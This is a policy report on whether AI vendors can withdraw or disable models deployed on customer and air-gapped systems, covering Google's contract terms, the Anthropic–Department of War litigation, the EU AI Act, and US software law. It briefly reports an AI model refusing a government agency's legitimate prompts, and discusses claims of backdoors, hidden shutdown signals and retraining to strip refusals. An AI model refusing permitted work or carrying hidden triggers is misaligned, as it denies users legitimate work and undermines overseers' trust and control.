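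Google normally gives a year's notice before it stops maintaining software. If there is "a material security risk", it can drop a version sooner and require an upgrade. These terms don't define that phrase. A flaw that lets intruders in would clearly qualify, but Google and a customer could disagree about whether the phrase covers a model that works as designed and turns out to give useful help with a biological weapon.

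Google's warranty includes something close to a product recall. Google promises that the software will perform as documented for a year after delivery. If it doesn't, and Google thinks a repair or replacement wouldn't be commercially reasonable, Google notifies the customer, who must stop using the software immediately and gets a refund or credit. This clause probably wouldn't cover the model that helps with weapons either, because that model may be performing as documented.

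Google can also suspend a customer's use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules. For its AI services, it can do so if it merely suspects that the customer is reverse engineering them or using them to build a competing product. But at an isolated site that the customer operates, Google can only send notice of the suspension, and someone there has to turn the model off.

Google doesn't explain in these terms how it would detect a breach at an isolated site, so the last column of this table is inferred from who is present there.

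| What the contract requires | Who carries it out | How Google would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Make no copies beyond normal use and reasonable backups | The customer | From the customer, or if a copy turns up elsewhere |
| Install new releases within 30 days | The customer | From the customer, perhaps when it asks for help with an old version |
| Report leaks and unauthorised access promptly | The customer | If a copy turns up elsewhere |
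| Stop using a model that Google has suspended | The customer | From the customer |
| Delete all models when use ends | The customer | From the customer, or if a copy turns up elsewhere |
| Keep certain generative models inside a Google-operated installation | Google | From its own operators |

Google also applies the "Reporting Verification" provisions of the customer's main agreement to its security rules, which presumably lets it verify what the customer reports about access and leaks. It doesn't repeat those provisions in its deletion requirement. Cohere's terms are stricter about deletion, since Cohere can demand a certificate of deletion and audit the customer.

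Deletion is even harder to check when the customer has retrained a Google model on its own data. Google requires the customer to delete the retrained model too, but promises not to access or use it, even after the contract ends.

Google avoids most of these problems for its most capable models, the generative foundation models, by providing them on the air-gapped cloud only in installations that it operates. Customers reach these models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API, formerly Vertex AI. They get no licence to the models, may use them only through the interface that Google provides, and may not download any part of them.

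This arrangement resembles a hosted model inside the customer's own security perimeter. Google's operators can presumably stop or delete a model by hand, which Google could not do by letter. Google still has to tell them to do it, and the customer still decides who may enter the site and what they may carry in, so Google can withdraw the model only as long as the customer keeps admitting its operators.

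### What Anthropic could do after delivering Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

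Anthropic's usage policy for the Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

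On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later, and formal determinations under two statutes followed on 3 March.

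The Department based its case on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that a government lawyer said at a hearing in March that Anthropic might object to something the Department was doing and manipulate the software so that it stopped working as expected.

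Michael was describing the power to withdraw a model, and Anthropic replied that it had none. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that once Claude is in a classified environment, the company has no access to the model, can't see how the Department uses it, and has no technical means to disable or alter it. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment.

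The California court accepted this account, which the government hadn't rebutted. Anthropic had an interest in describing itself as powerless, but the government, which ran the classified systems and had a strong reason to find a backdoor, produced no evidence of one. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The court's description of updates explains why Anthropic can't use them to take control. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and hand it to the Department or a main contractor, because it can't patch a model as a software company patches a program. Cloud providers and the Department then test the new model's security and behaviour, using prompts that imitate real work, and compare the results with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to their questions and feedback but doesn't run or supervise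 the tests. The new model replaces the old one only after passing them.

If Anthropic had discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could have warned the Department, stopped supplying the faulty version and offered a replacement. It couldn't have made anyone install the replacement or remove the original. It might have asked the contractor or the cloud provider to act, since they were closer to the servers, but they would have needed a good reason to switch off a military customer's software at a supplier's request.

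Anthropic also lacked the information it would need to decide when to intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software contractor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. If the complaint was accurate, Anthropic learned about the operation from people, since it couldn't have found out through its software.

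In another declaration, Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their two limits if the Department called for permission when the need arose. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Anthropic denied wanting one. Even if Michael was right, Anthropic couldn't have enforced a refusal. If the Department had gone ahead anyway, it would have broken its contract, but the model would have kept running and, unless its training led it to refuse, kept answering.

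### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She entered final judgment and vacated the designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026).

The statute before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. She held that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism of the government, and that it had violated the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's conduct counted heavily against it. Days before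 calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

By the time of the August ruling, the government had mostly dropped its claim about remote access. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and political judgments. This is a more serious concern on an isolated network, because a vendor that changes the model in advance doesn't need access later. Lin noted that the government's record contained nothing about the Department's ability to test each model before deployment, or about why those tests would miss a hidden bias.

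Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His objection applies more strongly to limits built into the model than to limits in the contract. In an emergency, a commander can ignore a contract term and leave the legal dispute for later, but if the model refuses, the commander has to find another way to do the work.

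In the other case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao sounded sceptical of Anthropic's position at the hearing in May.

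On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to the National Law Review, Katsas, writing for the majority, applied the last phrase to Anthropic because it had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training in restrictions that stop it from performing certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" implied a bad motive. Katsas replied that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons.

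The majority also accepted that no less drastic step would have been enough. Anthropic said the Department could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, without calling the company a national-security threat. Katsas thought that an ordinary termination giving the same reasons would have been just as damaging, and that the Department could choose to stop using Claude altogether rather than slowly review each system that used it. He also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

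Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have read "otherwise manipulate" in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so that it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in November.

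The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk because the statutes use different words. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under her statute. The rulings do conflict over why the Department acted. Lin attributed its action largely to Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas attributed it to Anthropic's position in the contract talks. The D.C. ruling lets the Department keep excluding Anthropic even though the Department lost in California.

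That ruling could also discourage vendors from building in ways to withdraw the models they sell to the US government. The National Law Review warns that the government could now treat ordinary commercial features, such as the ability to cut off a customer that doesn't pay or to push out software updates, as supply-chain risks. It seems the government could make the same argument about an expiring licence or a remote shutdown. The majority dealt with restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, and the Secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But a vendor that wants government business may still leave such features out, especially where procurement rules, covered in the section on law, already favour irrevocable licences.

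### Limits that travel with the weights

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Of these three protections, only the training can do much on a classified network without the customer's cooperation.

A developer can train a model so that it tends to refuse certain requests, and this restriction works offline because training changes the model's weights. The model produces a refusal through the same calculation as any other answer, so it needs no server, key or correct clock to refuse. Every exact copy of the weights has the same tendency, including backups and stolen copies.

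A trained-in limit is still a weak substitute for withdrawing the model. As with an expiry date, the vendor has to set the limit before delivery and may not know about the danger by then. The limit also blocks only some requests, so the model remains available for everything else.

The model can't easily verify who is using it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work. The California court found no evidence that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the solution. At an isolated site, a similar mistake would have been harder to correct if the fix required a new model, because the government would first have had to test and approve it.

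A customer with readable weights and enough skill could remove such limits by retraining the model to refuse less often. Locked hardware makes this harder by keeping the weights out of reach, so the two forms of control work better together. Even without tampering, training doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold, because models don't always behave as their developers intended.

It is also unclear how much the training restricted Claude Gov. Anthropic describes Claude Gov's safety guardrails as different from those of the standard models. For instance, it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial models might refuse. Lin called the usage policy, which contained the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, "a purely contractual limit". The D.C. majority focused on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. Neither description establishes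 that Claude Gov would have refused an order to do what the policy prohibited.

A vendor that relies on trained-in limits should tell the customer what they are before delivery. The customer can then test for them and decide whether to accept the model. Disclosure wouldn't have satisfied the D.C. majority, because its reading didn't depend on motive, but secrecy would be far worse. A vendor could try to train a model to stop working when it receives a hidden signal, and Henderson's narrower reading would probably cover that as well.

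### How the customer removed Claude

Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude from the Department. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover if the Department wanted another supplier. The Department ordered the removal itself, in a memorandum that Lin dates to 5 March and Anthropic to 6 March. The Department's Chief Information Officer told all parts of the Department in the memorandum to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. Counting from 5 March, the deadline was 1 September.

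Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. A vendor that wanted to withdraw its model for safety reasons could face the same pressure from a customer that still needed it.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the military. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced that it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks, which suggests that Claude was running somewhere else and the agency only had to cut the connection. The military had built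 Claude into systems in operational use, so it had to find replacements.

The armed forces were still using Claude in late March, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner. Lin's injunction that month expressly left the Department free to change suppliers by lawful means, and the designation under the other statute was still in force.

The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Clearinghouse doesn't record that the removal was completed. In April, the National Security Agency, part of the Department, started to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports that Lin cited. After the D.C. ruling in September, when the 180 days had already passed, The National Law Review told contractors to expect enforcement of the ban to speed up.

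The government is checking whether its contractors have stopped using Claude largely by asking them. Companies across the defence industry have received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some can't easily give a clear answer. The ban applies to products a contractor uses to perform a federal contract, but Claude may be inside software from another company that the contractor uses throughout its business, or in a personnel system that supports the contract only indirectly. Some contractors may remove all Anthropic products to be safe.

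Hegseth claimed an urgent national-security interest in excluding Anthropic, but the Department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic used the delay to argue that there was no emergency. The Department wanted Claude removed, controlled the systems and could give orders to its contractors. A vendor that asks a reluctant customer to remove a model has none of these advantages, so removal could take even longer. The vendor might get a quicker response if it could show that the model was dangerous to the customer.

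A year before this dispute, OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It had announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine, which Los Alamos planned to move to a classified network. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety in nuclear-security work, and that the work would involve a careful review of uses. For its later agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI insisted on cloud-only deployment, a condition discussed in the section on deciding whether a model should leave the vendor's servers.

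Researchers with security clearances could notice misuse at Los Alamos that OpenAI would never see from outside, and they could explain to the laboratory why a model had to be removed. But the laboratory runs the supercomputer, so its own staff would probably have to delete the weights.

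## What the law requires and what it lets a vendor disable

The law can give a vendor reasons both to withdraw a model and to leave it in place. In the European Union, regulators can tell a company to recall a model from its users. In the United States, a vendor that disables a customer's copy may owe the customer damages, and a federal agency has proposed contract terms that would make a vendor's licence irrevocable.

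### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mainly regulates AI systems, which are finished products, and has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. A provider is a company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

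Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines "recall" as any measure that aims to return a system deployers already have to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Stopping a model on a customer's server is therefore a recall.

Both definitions depend on a measure's aim. A provider that sends an update to disable a system has started a recall even if some machines never install the update. Neither definition mentions deleting the weights or proving that a copy has stopped running.

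Article 20 creates the main duty to act. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as judging whether a person is creditworthy.

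Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

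Article 93 covers the recall of a model, whereas Article 3 defines recall only for an AI system supplied to deployers. The Commission would probably give the word the same meaning in both articles. But when a vendor licenses a model to a company that builds its own product on it, the text doesn't make clear whether recalling the model also means recalling every product that contains it.

A voluntary code of practice helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to qualify. Companies that sign the code agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including after release, and to add safeguards and reassess the model if the risks are unacceptable.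 Measure 4.2 also lists withdrawing or recalling the model as a step to take when necessary.

According to the code, providers may need agreements with licensees to share information about risks. A vendor whose model runs on an air-gapped network would depend on such an agreement because it can't monitor the model directly.

### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it kept the original schedule for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that under that schedule, enforcement, including recalls, could begin on 2 August 2026.

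| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions of recall and withdrawal (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on certain systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20), for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
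| The same duty, for high-risk systems covered by product-safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

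This exemption gives providers a reason to leave old models in place. Replacing a model could count as a significant design change and bring the whole system under the new rules, while a system left unchanged stays exempt. Article 20 wouldn't require the provider of an exempt system to act, though other laws or its contract might.

### A phone, a bank and an isolated hospital

Suppose a phone maker finds a serious fault in the language model that its operating system uses to summarise messages. Summarising messages isn't a listed high-risk use, so Article 20 usually wouldn't apply even after 2027. The Commission could still request a recall under Article 93 if the model counts as general-purpose. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on their provider's own model, and lets it withdraw or recall those that break the Act.

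The phone maker could leave the model out of new phones and disable it on existing ones with an update or a server-side flag. Either method requires owners to connect their phones, and an update also requires them to accept it. Read literally, Article 3 counts disabling a model as a recall only if the model was made available to deployers, and most phone owners aren't deployers because they use their phones privately. Disabling the model would therefore be a recall on a company phone but not on the same phone in private use. EU product-safety law has its own definition of recall that covers consumers, but it is unclear whether that definition would apply to disabling a faulty model on a privately used phone.

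The ban on AI-generated intimate images could affect phones sooner. It can apply to a system that wasn't designed to make them if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. Under the Omnibus, the corrections must be reasonable for the system, given how the provider released and distributed it. The European Union gives open-source releases as an example. A phone maker that can update its image generator overnight should therefore expect regulators to demand more of it than of a developer that published its weights and can't recall them.

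Suppose the bank leases a language model, runs it on its own servers and uses it to assess individuals' loan applications. This is a listed high-risk use. If the vendor sold the bank a finished credit-scoring system, the vendor is the provider and Article 20 applies to it. If the bank built the system around a general-purpose model, the bank is probably the provider, because it developed the system and put it into service for its own use. The bank itself would then have to stop the system.

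In that second arrangement, the bank and the vendor must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply. They should use it to settle who shuts down the model, how quickly, and what happens to backups. A vendor that has to recall the model can send an update or refuse to renew the lease, but refusing renewal won't satisfy a duty to act immediately if the lease has months left. The vendor would need the bank to install the update or turn off the model, and to confirm that it had done so.

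An air-gapped hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients would also have a high-risk system. If the system is faulty, the provider can stop new sales, warn the hospital and send a corrected version through an approved transfer, but only the hospital can install that version or switch the system off. Under the Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people will have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty begins on the same dates as Article 20. A credible warning from the provider could therefore oblige the hospital to switch off a system that the provider cannot reach.

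The Act is less clear about how far a provider must go if the hospital ignores the warning. A measure counts as a recall if it aims to disable the system, but Article 20 requires the "necessary" corrective actions, and a regulator might decide that a letter wasn't enough. It might also ask why the provider delivered a high-risk system without a way to stop it, although the Act doesn't expressly require an expiry date or a remote shutdown. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it wouldn't help with a model on a classified military network.

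### California's shutdown clause

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability for the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. The bill's author added that limit after developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

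The duty would have been hard to apply to on-premises copies. A vendor arguably controls a customer's copy if it can stop that copy remotely, but not if it delivered the model without a way to do so. On that reading, vendors could have avoided the duty by giving up the power to withdraw their models. A rule meant to preserve that power would have to require it before delivery. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to require the same of partners that hold their model weights.

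### When disabling a customer's copy is unlawful

American lawyers call it electronic self-help when a software vendor disables a customer's licensed copy during a dispute instead of going to court. Vendors did this long before they sold AI models, sometimes with code the customer didn't know about.

In *Franks & Son v. Information Solutions* (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma stopped a vendor from using hidden "drop dead" code against a customer that hadn't known about the code when it signed the contract. Three years later, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.*, a federal court in Minnesota sided with a vendor that had remotely deactivated software after its customers stopped paying, as the contract allowed. An appeals court upheld the result.

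In 1990 the software company Logisticon remotely disabled warehouse software at Revlon, a cosmetics company that was withholding payment because it considered the software defective. Revlon's main distribution centres stopped shipping for about three days. The companies later settled, so no court ruled on the dispute. Logisticon may have had a valid claim to payment, but it enforced that claim itself before any judge heard Revlon's complaint.

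Federal computer-crime law prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and a customer can sue under it. A vendor has a much stronger defence if it described the disabling mechanism in the contract than if it hid the code, because disclosure lets it argue that the customer authorised the mechanism.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model statute for software licences, tried to set rules for self-help, in which a vendor disables a product without a court order. Supporters considered self-help an efficient way for small software companies to enforce their rights, according to SCL's *UCITA*. Software users objected that vendors could use it merely because they believed the customer had seriously breached the licence. Network Computing compared this to evicting a tenant without due process, and reported that a later version of UCITA removed the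 permission for self-help.

Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA, and Virginia's law still allows self-help under strict conditions. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* bans it in mass-market transactions, whatever the contract provides. In other transactions, the customer must agree to a term allowing it, separately from the licence as a whole. The term must name a person to receive notice, and the vendor must give that person 45 days' notice, describing the alleged breach and providing a contact.

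A vendor that breaks these rules must compensate the customer for direct and incidental losses. If it gave no notice, it can also be liable for wider losses caused by the shutdown, even if the licence excludes them. For a bank that can't process loans, those could be far larger than the licence fee. The parties can't agree to weaken these protections before a breach occurs, but they can agree to strengthen them or ban self-help completely.

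Even a vendor that gives proper notice can't use self-help if it has reason to know that doing so will substantially harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that substantially affects people outside the dispute. A Virginia vendor in a payment dispute with a hospital that relied on offline speech recognition would therefore have to go to court if a remote shutdown would endanger patients. The court must promptly consider a request for an injunction, and it can bar the vendor from disabling the software or the customer from misusing it.

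Virginia's version of UCITA treats an ordinary expiry date differently. A separate section, on "electronic regulation of performance", lets software stop at the end of an agreed term if the contract authorises this. The customer's right to use the software has ended by then, so the vendor isn't punishing a breach. The hospital therefore has much less protection if its licence expires than if the vendor shuts the software down in a dispute. The effect on patients could be the same, so the hospital should negotiate a grace period before it signs.

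These rules were written for disputes over breaches, and they fit a dangerous model badly. The customer may have obeyed every term, in which case the vendor has no breach to describe in its notice. A right to disable the model for safety would need its own clause. The vendor should describe the mechanism openly, define the dangers that allow its use, and get the customer's separate signature. The 45-day wait may not apply to a shutdown that isn't a response to a breach, but the statute doesn't address the question. A vendor that believes people are in immediate danger would have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit from the customer against the harm from leaving the model on.

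A vendor has a stronger legal basis for replacing a model on a phone than for disabling it. The ban in mass-market transactions concerns a vendor's rights after it cancels a licence, and a routine update doesn't cancel the licence. Virginia's law also lets a vendor erase a copy after peacefully regaining physical possession of it. That would cover a copy on a server that an isolated customer sends back for replacement, but only after the customer has handed over the server.

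### The US government's proposed irrevocable licence

On 6 March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts that many federal agencies buy through, proposed new terms for AI. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have given agencies an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose for the duration of the contract. According to the law firm Baker Botts, these terms would have overridden a vendor's conflicting commercial terms. For example, Cohere's standard licence is revocable, but an agency buying under the GSA clause could have disregarded that provision.

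GSA's draft AI clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The draft appeared soon after the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful" uses, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* cites as background.

GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing programme in March or April, but delayed it after companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. On 17 June it published a revised version for language models that process government data. The licence remained irrevocable, but GSA limited it to the duration and purposes of a particular contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026)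 explains. GSA also dropped the rule against policy-based refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

GSA officials said at a public session in July that they wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence, according to Alston & Bird. An irrevocable licence serves the second aim, because an agency that has built a model into its daily work doesn't want to lose it if the supplier dislikes a lawful use or wants a higher price.

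Companies also objected to other parts of the clause. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document-analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would be responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it has only a standard online agreement with that supplier and no power to negotiate. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in the June version but still considered some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. It also wanted clearer limits on which products the clause covers and more time to comply.

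The June draft gives contractors some protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA would have to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause, and the draft would cap contractors' liability for decommissioning. But the government would keep its right to end the contract early, while the vendor couldn't revoke the licence.

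A vendor could have the technical power to disable a model on an agency's own servers without having the legal right to do so. Suppose the agency has a three-year order and the software needs a new licence file every 30 days. The vendor could stop the model within about a month by refusing to renew the licence, but doing so in the first year would probably breach the contract. An expiry date at the end of the order would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help with a danger discovered earlier.

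Replacing the model might be easier to justify than stopping it. The June draft allows material changes but requires the contractor to give at least 30 days' notice of planned ones. An emergency replacement might not count as "planned", and a vendor could argue that a version it has withdrawn from every customer is no longer a commercially available feature. Either argument could fail, so a vendor would do better to ask for an explicit safety exception before accepting an order.

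GSA hadn't adopted the clause when the comment period closed on 3 August 2026. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA described the text as a draft for gathering feedback. It left open whether it would later proceed through formal rulemaking or a deviation, which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing rules.

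## Deciding whether a model should leave the vendor's servers

A vendor has the most control over a model before it delivers the first copy. It can keep the model on its own servers, deliver it with an expiry date, or deliver a weaker model instead. To choose, the vendor has to estimate how much harm a copy outside its control could do, and how long that copy would keep running after the vendor decided to withdraw it. It must weigh both against what the customer gains from running the model offline.

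The harm that misuse could add depends on what people could do without the copy. If anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, a criminal loses little when a vendor withdraws its own. Harm from a fault doesn't depend on which other models are available. For example, a model that misreads scans endangers patients at the hospital that uses it. A vendor may therefore need little power to withdraw a model over misuse but a lot to withdraw the same model over faults.

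| | Phone model with about 3 billion parameters | Frontier model on an air-gapped server |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a copy beyond reach | Adds little to what free models allow | Can be serious until open-weight models catch up |
| A fault in the model | Usually minor on each phone, but present on millions | Depends on what the customer lets the model do |
| Time to withdraw | Days with a server-side flag, months with a system update, never on some phones | Until the licence expires or the customer agrees |
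| Gain from offline use | Privacy, and answers without a connection | AI for data that can't leave the building |
| Likely substitute | A model on the vendor's servers | An open-weight model |

The decision depends heavily on what could be used instead. A phone can send its requests to a server, as Apple already does for its most demanding tasks, but an isolated site can't. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, argued that organisations limited to open-source models usually had to assemble the software and hardware themselves. Shirodkar, who runs this business at Google, cited regulation, national sovereignty, response times and the volume of data as reasons they couldn't use the cloud.

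Google has an obvious interest in this view, but Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made much the same argument to TechTarget. His clients were building on open models and found nothing wrong with them, but couldn't get the safety guardrails and liability protection that large companies want. He didn't expect most companies to keep generative AI on-premises in the long term, though he thought some of their data would never move to the cloud.

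If a site will run some model anyway, a proprietary one with a short lease leaves the vendor more control than an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw. This favours licensing the proprietary model, as long as it isn't much more capable than the open-weight model it replaces.

### Do small models need an off switch?

A vendor may need less power to withdraw a phone model if the model can do little harm, but the published evidence on that harm is indirect. When Apple announced its current 3-billion-parameter model, it reported results for instruction following, truthfulness, presentation and image understanding. Human graders preferred the model's text answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of prompts, and preferred the predecessor's on 23.3%. Those figures help in judging quality, but they don't measure how much the model would help someone plan an attack. Apple also had people try to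 provoke harmful answers, but its announcement gave no figures for the results.

A model's general ability gives a rough idea of the risk. The investor Tunguz claims that Gemma 4 E4B, a free Google model that runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier. He bases this on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, so the claim may not hold for other work. Even if it does, GPT-4o is now far behind newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and publishes *Open-weight models*, combines many tests into one capabilities index. It gave the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 129 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, 159 points.

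A person with a good desktop computer can already run a more capable model than those on phones. In August 2025, Epoch found that the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming processor, costing under $2,500, matched the most capable models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag could be longer because developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests, according to a copy of Epoch's analysis on the Longterm Wiki. Even so, someone seeking help with a crime would have more reason to download one of these models than to extract a weaker one from a phone.

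So the argument holds for misuse today, but it may not hold for long, because larger models have begun to reach phones. A language model normally has to fit into a device's working memory, which is small on a phone. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model avoids this limit by loading only the sections that suit each prompt. It has nearly seven times as many parameters as Apple's standard model, but it uses only a fraction of them at once, so it is unlikely to match an ordinary model of that size.

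Models of a given size are improving. Each year, developers need about a sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability, according to Epoch AI. A vendor that judges this year's on-phone model harmless should repeat the assessment for next year's, because it may not be able to recall every copy.

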